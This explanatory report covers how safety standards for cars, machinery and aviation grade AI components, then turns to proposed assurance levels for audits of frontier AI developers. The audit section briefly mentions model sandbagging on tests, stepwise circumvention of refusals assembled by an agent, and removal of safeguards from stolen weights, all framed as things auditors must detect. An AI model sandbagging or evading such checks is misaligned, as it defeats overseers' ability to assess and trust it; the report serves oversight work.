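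ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL. For highly automated cars, developers set a limit on the risk from the whole vehicle and divide it into performance requirements that they can check on each component. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this.

In December 2024, ISO added a third document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, known as PAS 8800, which extends both standards to AI. It also applies where ISO 21448 doesn't, for example to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO decided that AI has too many applications, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on the product or the development process. PAS 8800 therefore calls for developers to provide an assurance argument, which is a safety case for the AI parts of the particular vehicle.

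PAS 8800 adds no grade of its own. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain that PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system as a whole. ISO 26262 still covers conventional parts, even those within the AI system, such as a program that resizes images before they reach the network. So the ASIL still determines how strictly developers must write that program, but it doesn't set how many images they must collect.

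### From missed stop signs to a model and its data

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources that PAS 8800 recommends for setting requirements on the model. They include the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers assign to the AI system, the range of inputs it will receive, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation.

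BSI published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example by Hawkins (2025), a safety researcher at the University of York. The example concerns a network that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera. The vehicle's engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They then use the number of signs it will pass in that distance to calculate the highest acceptable probability of missing any one of them.

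The network doesn't make one decision per sign, because it sees the same sign in many frames as the car approaches. The engineers therefore consider the frame rate, how many detections the decision software needs before it acts, and how far away the car must start to brake. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the car's path.
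- Where there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 80 metres would suit a car travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. The car needs 67 metres to brake gently at 3 metres per second squared, and it travels another 10 metres during the half second needed to reach a decision. The requirement on false detections looks weaker than intended. At 30 frames a second, an error in 1% of frames means a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the software that tracks objects over time has to discard most of these false detections.

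The 95% figure could mean that the network detects each sign in 95 of every 100 frames, which would be ample. But if the testers count all frames together, a network could also reach 95% by detecting 19 signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth, perhaps because it is faded. A car that passes 20 stop signs in 1,000 miles would then miss one on average, unless a map or another sensor caught the mistake. The developers would have to limit the misses per sign as well as per frame.

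Hawkins next translates the three requirements into mean average precision, a measure that machine-learning engineers use. This score from 0 to 1 combines missed signs, false detections, and how well the box that the network draws overlaps the sign's true position. The network must score at least 0.90. A network can score well with few false detections but too many missed signs, so the developers must also show that a network that scores 0.90 or more meets all three original requirements.

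The network must also keep this score across six kinds of variation. Hawkins lists four strengths of rain, four of fog, four conditions of glare, three of general lighting, three degrees of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. These give

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

The data must include every combination that can occur. They must also contain equal numbers of each type of sign, show only signs used in Britain, and have labels that enclose the whole sign even when a branch hides part of it.

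The developers had about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 types of sign. An equal split would give about 1,200 images of each type, fewer than the number of combinations. The developers removed signs that Britain doesn't use, merged rare warnings about different animals into one type, and discarded surplus speed limits. They had too few images of heavy rain, so they made more with generative AI. They also used generative AI for glare, and simple mathematical models for fog.

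Synthetic images fill the gaps in the table of conditions, but the network may not learn to handle the real conditions from them. If the artificial rain has a regular pattern that real rain lacks, the network may learn to cope with that pattern instead. Hawkins has people check a random sample of the generated images for accuracy, which would catch obvious faults but probably not subtle ones.

The developers trained many candidate networks, kept those that met the requirements on a separate fifth of the images, and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People who had not worked on the network then assembled a verification set with extra images of extreme and difficult conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins requires the network to do at least as well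 in fog as a competent driver, so developers would still have to find out what visibility in metres this setting corresponds to and whether such a driver could see the sign in it.

If the network falls short, the problem goes back to the vehicle's engineers, who could forbid automated driving in thick fog, add a different sensor, or assign the network an easier requirement. Hawkins derives the 95%, the 0.90 and the list of weather conditions from this particular car and its intended use, not from an ASIL.

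### What the ASIL still decides

The ASIL has more influence on the parts around the model. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that could fail by turning the steering wheel too hard for any driver to resist. Preventing this requires ASIL D, but a simple limit on the steering force is enough and needs no cameras or AI. The car may still drift gently out of its lane, but an attentive driver can correct that, so ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management for this failure. Under ISO 21448, the developers can set a performance target such as one drift in 1,000 hours. Ten cars driving for 300 hours each without a drift would support this target at 95% confidence.

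Skoglund and colleagues apply the same idea to a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the network reports 60% when the battery is nearly full, the charger may keep charging, and the battery may overheat or catch fire. A conventional monitor reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. The developers can assign the high integrity level to the monitor, but only if it can intervene in every type of dangerous network failure. Otherwise some of the safety requirements still apply to the network, and its developers need further evidence, such as tests with deliberately corrupted sensor readings.

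This division doesn't work when nobody is watching the road. In BMW's traffic-jam system, the driver can't be expected to correct a gentle drift at once, so the perception software has to meet much of the safety requirement. Werling and colleagues say PAS 8800 doesn't solve the problem because it assumes that engineers have already divided the vehicle's target into requirements for each component.

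Werling and colleagues measure components separately and calculate the vehicle's failure probability from the results. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Werling and colleagues cautiously estimate their failure probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same person is about 1.1 in 100,000. Demonstrating the same probability by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data.

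The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume because the sensors use different physical principles. If heavy spray blinded two sensors at once in 1 in 10,000 encounters, the combined probability would rise to about 11 in 100,000, ten times the calculated figure. A test of 1,000 encounters would have less than a 10% chance of including such a case. Werling and colleagues present the example as a simplified first analysis, and their full method includes a study of how the sensors' performance depends on one another.

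Language models in cars raise problems that these documents barely cover. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers a case where a language model in a vehicle's control system responds too late for the car to steer. It finds the solutions in PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete, and notes that PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment.

ISO is already reworking the document. A list of new proposals from ISO (2026) includes a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements, both registered in February.

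Experts from China and the United States lead a separate international project that aims to set numerical limits. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state media report, the researcher Li Bo gives a limit for automated driving of one incident in 10,000 operating hours, which developers must divide among the AI subsystems in different driving situations. If four subsystems received equal shares, and any failure caused an incident, each could fail once in 40,000 hours. A hundred test cars could support a claim that a subsystem meets this limit by driving continuously for 50 days without a failure. But one incident in 10,000 hours is ten times the maximum rate of dangerous failures that SIL 1 allows, so the target is adequate only if most of these incidents are harmless or other safeguards catch them.

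### Uncertainty as a third kind of failure

The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61, for autonomous systems and systems that use AI, classes such errors as failures due to uncertainty, a category it adds to random hardware failures and systematic failures.

When a camera network misses a person in a dark jacket in dim light, there may be no faulty line of code to correct, unlike with the race condition. Retraining may make such errors rarer, but some will remain. A separate category for them lets engineers limit how often they occur without claiming to remove them all, which would answer Werling and colleagues' complaint about ISO 26262.

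Developers could also use the category to excuse avoidable errors. For example, a developer who never photographed wet floors might blame uncertainty for errors caused by that obvious gap in the data. Engineers still have to treat avoidable gaps as systematic failures. Despite the category's name, a second copy of the network would repeat the errors.

The rule keeps the idea of a level in its "trustworthiness performance level", which resembles the SIL but is meant to cover concerns such as security as well as safety. The level affects both the evidence about the model, including measures against uncertainty, and the design of the system around it. In this respect the rule goes further than PAS 8800, but a level for the model is only as useful as the methods for showing that the model meets it.

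### A safety case instead of a level

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, was first published in 2020 and has no integrity levels of its own. Instead, the manufacturer must write a safety case for the whole product, with claims, arguments and evidence, and an independent assessor must examine it. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls that the manufacturer must address or show to be irrelevant.

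It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its cars miss no more than 1 in 10,000 stop signs. To check this, the cars could report every stop sign on the map that the network missed. If the rate reached 3 in 10,000, the claim would be false, and the manufacturer would have to correct the car or the argument even if nobody had crashed.

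Such indicators suit learned components well because the components' surroundings may change after release. They can't replace evidence gathered before release, because the system would then be tested on its first passengers. They also require an independent way to detect failures. For example, checking against a map can reveal a missed stop sign but not a missed pedestrian.

UL 4600 does not assign integrity levels, so the evidence required of the model and of the architecture depends on what the manufacturer claims. This flexibility lets the standard cover technology that its writers did not foresee, and manufacturers can still use ISO 26262 and its ASILs as part of their evidence. However, two manufacturers could choose different limits for the same risk and both produce a well-argued case. Much then depends on the assessor, who may find a plausible argument harder to reject than a table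 with an empty row.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell machines in the European Union must also comply with the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230. It singles out safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in.

Manufacturers may check the conformity of most machines themselves. For these components and built-in systems, an independent organisation known as a notified body must take part in the assessment, even if the manufacturer has followed all relevant European standards. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy, the regulation also requires that the machine stay within its defined task and space, that people can correct it at any time, and that data on its safety-related decisions be kept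 for a year.

Manufacturers still take the integrity level from machinery standards, because the regulation doesn't set a SIL or limit how many errors a network may make. The use of machine learning determines who has to check the safety function, regardless of how severe the harm could be. The usage levels in TR 5469 don't depend on severity either.

The term "self-evolving" is also open to dispute. A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. The robot-arm camera's weights are frozen before sale, so its manufacturer could argue that its behaviour no longer evolves. A regulator could reply that the behaviour evolved during training, and that an outside check is needed because nobody wrote that behaviour down.

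## How aviation grades AI components

Under both TR 5469 and PAS 8800, engineers must decide for themselves how much more evidence a trained model needs when its function has a higher SIL or ASIL. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) went further in 2024 with a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which sets about 130 objectives for developers. The objectives that apply depend on two grades, one for how much authority the AI has and one for how much harm its failure could do. The paper is not law. EASA wrote it to prepare for later rules, but can already refer to it when a company seeks approval for a particular product.

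### Authority and criticality

The grade for authority is the AI level. Suppose an aircraft has a camera and a neural network that looks for other aircraft nearby. The AI level depends on what the designers let the system do:

| AI level | Division of authority | What the traffic detector might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system supplies information, and the pilot decides and acts | Mark other aircraft on a display |
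| 1B | The system helps the pilot choose, and the pilot decides and acts | Suggest a left turn |
| 2A | The system can act to help the pilot reach a goal, and the pilot can override it | Make the turn while the pilot watches |
| 2B | The system and the pilot share a goal, and the pilot can override it | Work out a new route with the pilot, then fly part of it |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person monitors it remotely | Steer a drone whose supervisor is on the ground |
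| 3B | The system decides and acts with nobody involved | Steer a drone that has no supervisor |

Aviation grades an AI component's criticality by the usual assurance level, which is the DAL for equipment on aircraft and the software assurance level (SWAL) for air traffic control. The SWAL runs from 1, the strictest, to 4.

EASA calls the two grades "rather independent". A display that draws the runway for a pilot landing in fog is at level 1A because the pilot makes every decision, but an error in the runway's position could cause a crash. A system that dims the cabin lights without human approval could be at level 3B and have no effect on safety.

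The US military standard combines autonomy and failure severity in one index, so software with more autonomy generally gets a stricter index. In EASA's scheme, more autonomy adds objectives about how people and the AI work together, but it raises the DAL only if it makes the effects of a failure worse.

### One objective across the levels

For each objective and assurance level, EASA requires developers to meet the objective and have someone independent confirm it, requires them only to meet it, or lets them leave it out. Some objectives apply to all the AI levels that the paper covers (1A to 2B), while others apply only from 1B, 2A or 2B upward.

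Objective LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are upper limits, with a stated confidence, on how often a network will be wrong about new data from the conditions it was trained for. EASA cites LM-04 in explaining why it will accept unsupervised learning, which works without labelled examples, only at DAL D. Developers do not yet have mature ways to calculate the bounds for such systems. This reasoning implies that developers may omit LM-04 at level D but must meet it from level C upwards.

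If the traffic detector were at level D, its developers would only have to report how many aircraft it missed in testing. At level C, they would also have to state a limit on misses in advance and show that the test results are consistent with it. The AI level makes little difference here, because missing an aircraft is the same error whether the pilot or the autopilot would have responded.

The AI level matters more for the 44 objectives on human factors. One objective is that the system can detect a user's poor decision in an urgent situation and raise an alert. Another is that it can change how it shares tasks with the user. A simple traffic display needs neither ability, but a system that flies part of the route with the pilot probably needs both.

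In this grid, unlike in TR 5469, the evidence required about the model itself depends on the harm a failure could do. Like DO-178C, the grid mostly lists what developers have to show. The required detection rate still has to come from the analysis of the particular aircraft.

### Learning assurance

Developers can't trace requirements to a trained network's weights, so EASA proposes learning assurance instead. Developers have to show, with as much confidence as the assurance level requires, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They also have to show that the network performs as required, generalizes to new data and withstands difficult conditions.

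EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, had worked out the steps in two joint studies. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a "W-shaped" process, which adds a second descent and climb to the V that engineers traditionally draw from requirements down to code and back up through testing. For the traffic detector, it would go roughly as follows:

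1. Engineers write requirements for the network and define its operational design domain, such as daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, and aircraft up to 3 kilometres away.
2. They collect and label images from across that domain, and divide them into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set.
3. They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success, then train candidates and select one.
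4. They evaluate that network on the test set and study the cases in which it fails.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again there.
6. They check independently that the data matched the requirements and that everyone used them correctly.

The second round of testing is necessary because conversion can change the network's outputs. For example, engineers may round each weight from 32 bits to 8 to save memory, and the converted network may then miss a faint aircraft that the original barely detected.

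Cima and colleagues also warn against evaluating many networks on the test set without careful controls. Suppose a team has 100 networks that each miss 1 aircraft in 100, independently of one another. On 1,000 test images, an average network will miss about 10. The luckiest will probably miss only about 3, so a team that picks that network will think its miss rate is about a third of what it really is.

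The generalisation bound is harder to obtain. When training selects one network from N possible networks, a simple bound that holds with 95% confidence is

true error rate ≤ error rate on the training images + √((ln N + ln 20) ÷ 2n),

where n is the number of independent training images. A small network might have a million weights of 32 bits each, which gives 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks and makes ln N about 22 million. With 100,000 images, the square root comes to about 10.5. The developers would have proved that the network is wrong no more than 1,050% of the time. To reduce that term to 1%, they would need about 110 billion images.

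Researchers have found much tighter bounds, but none that approach the rates aviation needs for its more serious failure conditions. Testing the finished network on new images gives far better figures, and under another of EASA's objectives, developers check their predicted bound this way. For the strictest claims, however, the limits of testing apply again.

### A level and an error rate for the same network

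For conventional software, RTCA never attached a failure rate to an assurance level (DAL). Cima and colleagues use both an assurance level and a failure rate for a neural network. The level governs how strictly the network's makers develop and check it. Engineers also use the network's measured performance and known types of failure in the aircraft's safety assessment.

In their case study of a traffic detector made by Daedalean, they start from the hazards and failure conditions the network contributes to, and assign DALs to the network and the components around it. The level therefore applies to the network's function on this aircraft, much as a SIL applies to a safety function.

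Two of those surrounding components affect how much a wrong answer matters. One is a conventional tracking filter, which combines detections from successive frames. Suppose the network misses an aircraft in one of every ten frames, and the filter reports any aircraft detected in at least three of five frames. If the misses were independent, the filter would fail to report an aircraft in only about 1 in 117 groups of five. But as with the stop signs, misses in successive frames are not independent, so the engineers would have to measure the miss rate per group instead of calculating it.

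The other component checks whether the camera's images still resemble the data the network was designed for. If the aircraft flies into snow and the training images contained none, the network's measured performance no longer applies, and the system can warn the pilot not to rely on it. EASA's concept paper also calls for this kind of monitoring. Such a check can miss an unfamiliar scene that looks ordinary.

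### The limit on criticality

EASA acknowledged in 2024 that it had little operating experience with its guidance, and that some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels had no accepted means of compliance. It therefore said it would at first accept supervised learning only if the AI part of the system contained no item at DAL A or B. On a large aircraft, this keeps neural networks out of roles that need the levels normally required for catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. EASA plans to review the limit as it gains experience.

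The limit is stricter for air traffic control. EASA accepts networks at DAL C but excludes them at SWAL 2, even though its grid puts both levels in the same column, which suggests that it regards them as equally demanding.

EASA also doesn't allow a reduced assurance level for items within the AI part. Ordinary aircraft rules sometimes let a manufacturer meet a level B requirement with two independent level C items, but this restriction prevents a manufacturer from doing so with two networks. The restriction is sensible because separately trained models often make the same mistakes.

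EASA's restriction is less clear when a conventional monitor sits outside the AI part. The ordinary rules would let a manufacturer pair a level A monitor with an independent level C network, even where a joint failure would be catastrophic. On a narrow reading, the restriction doesn't affect this, because it covers only items inside the AI part. On a broader reading, the network must keep the full level of the function it serves, even with the monitor. Much of the restriction's practical effect depends on which reading EASA adopts.

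### The 2025 proposal and what followed

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's summary, the notice sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the requirements of the EU AI Act. They cover AI systems that assist people (level 1) or work with them (level 2). A second proposal will connect these general specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields.

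In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a flight-training trade article, EASA says the proposal initially limits the criticality of AI systems and bars safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers may still retrain a network on the ground and release the new version through a documented change process.

Learning in service is banned because learning assurance applies only to the network that was tested. If 500 aircraft each adjusted their networks after every flight, the fleet would soon have 500 different networks, and the test results would apply to none of them. The drawback of the ban is that a network will keep making a newly discovered mistake until its developers have retrained, retested and reissued it.

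AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave the consultation period as three months, but comments did not close until March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

In *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*, EASA (2026) announced a draft third issue of its guidance, which adds advanced automation at AI level 3. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a level 0 for systems that process information in the background without any link to a decision.

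*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two ways to oversee a level 3 system. A person may watch remotely and step in after an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" may do the work of a watchful human. The second is a monitor, and it has the usual difficulty if it is itself a learned model.

The essay adds that the draft would cautiously allow off-the-shelf language models, under strict limits on criticality. The 2024 paper says developers who reuse a commercial model should analyse the functions they don't need and prepare to deactivate them. For a network that recognises 43 types of road sign, that might mean ignoring 20 of the outputs. It could be harder for a language model, because one that summarises weather reports can also write poems and give medical advice, and no separate part of it produces the poems. A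 developer could restrict the model's inputs and outputs, but it would still have those abilities.

EASA is more lenient about AI that engineers use as a tool. If engineers fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own. A company could therefore use a language model to draft flight software, provided it then checked the software as DO-178C requires. If the company relied on the model for that check, it would have to qualify the model to a level that matches the risk.

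### The joint industry standard

EASA's objectives don't specify which methods are good enough, and EASA looks to industry standards to fill some of these gaps. The most important is a joint project of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation equipment standards. EUROCAE calls the document ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

Members of the working group have publicly outlined the standard. It treats the trained model and the conventional code around it as one "machine learning constituent". Developers write requirements for the constituent and define its operational design domain, then manage the data, train the model and verify it. They finish with an exact description of the model. Other engineers can implement that description under the existing standards for aircraft software and hardware, because the trained model is by then a fixed calculation.

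With this division, the new methods apply where the old ones fail. An assessor can require the programmers who implement the description to meet DO-178C in full, but the model's developers must determine before the handover whether the network will recognise a glider.

EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026 and a working group meeting on 7 December. Reports with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due by mid-2027. The core standard covers models that developers train on labelled data and then freeze, so it will help only a little with the newer techniques in EASA's draft.

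### The American approach

The FAA has not based its policy on a general scale of AI levels. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours starting with less critical applications and using that experience to write guidance. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It also warns against describing AI in human terms, since responsibility lies with the people who design and operate the system, so FAA engineers would probably be uneasy with a grade called "human-AI teaming".

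When existing guidance does not cover a new technology, the FAA agrees on the means of compliance with each applicant. A company with a traffic detector can therefore negotiate evidence that fits its product, without waiting for rules that also suit air traffic control and maintenance. The next company may not learn much from that agreement, because many of the details are commercially confidential. European developers can see most of EASA's expectations years in advance, but nobody yet knows how to produce some of the evidence EASA expects.

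The two approaches are more similar in practice than on paper. EASA expects to handle its first AI applications through special conditions for individual projects. It considers its existing rules on failure conditions valid for AI, so a catastrophic failure must remain as improbable as before. Both agencies are relying on the same joint standard and starting with frozen models in less critical roles.

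### Whether the limit is in the right place

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would be stricter than EASA. In Halldale's article, it warns against rules that might grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations, and calls "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. Applied literally, its objection to black boxes would exclude most deep neural networks at any assurance level. That seems excessive for a display that points out traffic the pilot might have missed, provided the pilot keeps looking out of the window.

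The opposite complaint is that certifiers count the accidents a system causes but ignore those it prevents. Suppose a type of aircraft has 10 mid-air collisions in 10 million flight hours. A detector that steers automatically would prevent 5 but cause 1 by swerving at the wrong moment. Collisions would fall from 10 to 6, yet a conventional assessment would be based mainly on the 1 caused by the detector.

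EASA's draft third issue responds to this with a "net safety benefit". According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could have its required assurance level reduced by one, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. If hazardous conditions qualified, a role that now needs DAL B would need only DAL C, so a network could fill it under the existing limit. The developer would first have to show that the system really prevents the 5 collisions. The draft suggests gathering this evidence in "shadow operations", where the system runs on real flights without influencing them.

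The boundary between B and C is also close to the point where direct testing stops being practical. A major failure condition, the usual one for DAL C, is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 airliners in shadow operation could fly in about a year. A hazardous condition is allowed only once in 10 million hours, and the same 100 airliners would need about a century to support that figure. EASA's boundary is therefore reasonable for large aircraft, although EASA justified it by the lack of accepted methods, not by test hours.

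The same reasoning is less reassuring for light aircraft, because regulators accept a sliding scale for them. Under the FAA's guidance, functions on the lightest single-engine aeroplanes need only DAL C and a failure rate of one in a million hours, even when a failure would be catastrophic. A limit that excludes only DAL A and B would therefore exclude nothing on such an aeroplane. Demonstrating that failure rate takes 3 million failure-free hours, which 1,000 light aircraft each flying 150 hours a year would need 20 years to accumulate.

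## AI assurance levels for audits of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI assurance levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence people can place in an outside audit of a frontier AI developer. The levels run from AAL-1, limited assurance, to AAL-4, very high assurance. The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. EASA can grade a traffic detector because it knows which aircraft will carry it and what could happen if it misses another aircraft, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no product with such a defined use.

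A SIL 3 shutdown function may fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. An AAL-3 audit implies no such failure rate, and its auditors could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Bloomfield and Rushby wanted assessors to judge safety and confidence separately, and an AAL expresses only confidence in the audit's conclusions. Companies may fix problems before the auditors publish, so most published conclusions will probably be favourable, and readers could easily miss that a high AAL doesn't itself indicate safety.

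### What auditors do at each level

| Level | Duration | Who audits | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One evaluation organisation or small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
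| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors, whom the company does not pay | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the last two dates depend on significant investment beginning soon.

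Suppose a developer sells a chatbot and claims that its filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. At AAL-1, the auditors send their own test requests through the API, the interface that customers' programs use. They can try several versions of the model and switch the filter off. They also read an overview of the safeguards and interview a few key staff. These checks should reveal any safeguard that plainly fails and abilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working attack code. But the auditors take the company's word for most other things, including how it trained the model. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

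At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read its safety case and release records, and interview staff in several departments. They look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs poorly on a test. They also compare statistical signatures of the model's outputs to check that customers are getting the audited model. They can report that they reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its release procedure for this model. They should catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but they assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

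At AAL-3, the auditors may examine any system or decision. They have the model's weights and training data, watch major decisions as the company makes them, and monitor its computers for undisclosed training. They could conclude that they can continuously see all major training runs and that the company has hidden none above an agreed size. They still assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

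AAL-4 auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. They use tamper-evident logs and chips that give cryptographic proof of their configuration. They also inspect sites without warning, destroy sample chips to look for alterations, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The audit teams must share no dependencies, for the same reason that engineers keep redundant shutdown channels apart. The teams could confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on training its models for dangerous capabilities, even if it tried to evade those limits, but they could still miss an unanticipated evasion technique. Brundage and colleagues envisage uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

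As the level rises, the subject of these sample conclusions shifts from what a model can do (AAL-1) to what a company did with its computers (AAL-3 and AAL-4), and none of them includes a failure rate.

### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

An audit can be accurate about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms.

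A developer might offer its chatbot for audit while its researchers use a stronger model with fewer safeguards. The auditors could correctly approve the chatbot and miss the greater danger. The paper calls this portfolio blindness.

Configuration drift occurs when the company changes a system after the audit. The company could keep the same weights but loosen the filter's threshold or let the chatbot run programs, and the audit would then no longer describe the current product.

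A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse to write a complete attack but help with each harmless-looking step, and an agent program could put the steps together. Conversely, good controls can make a dangerous model fairly safe to use.

The fourth error is to examine the wrong security boundary. A company might protect its public API well but leave the stored weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filter, so even a filter that never failed would not protect against the thief. According to the paper, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

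Because of these errors, Brundage and colleagues grade evidence about the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. The IEC assigns a SIL to the whole chain of sensor, controller and valve for a similar reason. Engineers can draw that chain on one page, whereas a company's list of models and permissions may change every week. At AAL-3, certification would lapse automatically when something important changed.

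### When the company may be lying

Integrity levels for equipment do not account for deliberate deception. A relay cannot deliberately conceal its wear, and engineers who calculate a valve's PFD assume that the maintenance records are true. IEC's independent assessors are there mainly to catch mistakes.

That assumption can fail in traditional industries too. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself, under authority delegated by the FAA. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

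A clean audit gives the public stronger evidence against deception when auditors are more likely to catch it. Suppose that 1 in 20 developers conceals a serious problem and that auditors never accuse an honest one. If auditors catch 20% of concealments, a clean report lowers the chance that a developer is hiding something from 5% to about 4%. If they catch 90%, it falls to about 0.5%. Moving from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is meant to produce this kind of improvement, but nobody has measured detection rates at any AAL, so the steps between AALs have no fixed size, unlike the tenfold steps between SILs.

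One method for the higher levels is compute accounting, in which auditors compare a company's computing capacity with the work it has declared. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10²² useful operations a year, and the auditors can account for 97% of their use. The remaining 3% could have supplied at most 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the auditors can rule out a hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations. If they could account for only 90%, the remaining 10% would be enough for such a run.

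The technical checks work for large training runs, but removing a finished model's safeguards may take a tiny fraction of that computing power, and an employee can carry weights out of the building on a USB stick. AAL-4 therefore adds inspections and whistleblower rewards.

### Limited and reasonable assurance in accounting

Accountants have long distinguished between two levels of assurance. In a review, they mostly question managers and look for figures that don't fit. They give limited assurance, typically by reporting that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. In a full audit, they gather much more evidence, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance. They give reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, by stating a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects.

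The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is worded negatively, like the conclusion of an accountant's review, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call such work an audit. They equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance and add two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, which provide more assurance than accountants normally offer.

Those extra levels exist because financial audits have a weak record of detecting fraud. Wirecard's auditor approved the German payments company's accounts for years before it collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion it claimed to hold turned out to be missing. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep its client happy. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit scheme must either openly exclude deception or obtain unusually deep access. They also want research into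 ways of funding audits that don't depend on the audited company.

Accountants can also express an error in money and agree on how large it must be to matter. AI auditors have no common unit for comparing a weaker filter with a badly kept release log, and they have not agreed on how large a change to a model should trigger a new audit.

### What happened to assurance levels in computer security

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security products, is a closer precedent. It defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Like AALs, they grade how thoroughly a product has been examined, not how secure it is. At EAL1, evaluators check that the security functions work as described. At EAL4, they also study the design and some of the source code, and at EAL7, developers must support the design with formal proofs. The developer specifies which threats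 the product should resist and what it assumes about its operating environment.

Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002. The security requirements used in the evaluation assumed well-managed users who were not hostile. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The evaluators may have done everything EAL4 required, but they evaluated the product for a much less hostile setting than the one in which most people used it. The certificate was also subject to configuration drift, because it applied to one exact version and an owner who installed later security patches no longer had the certified product.

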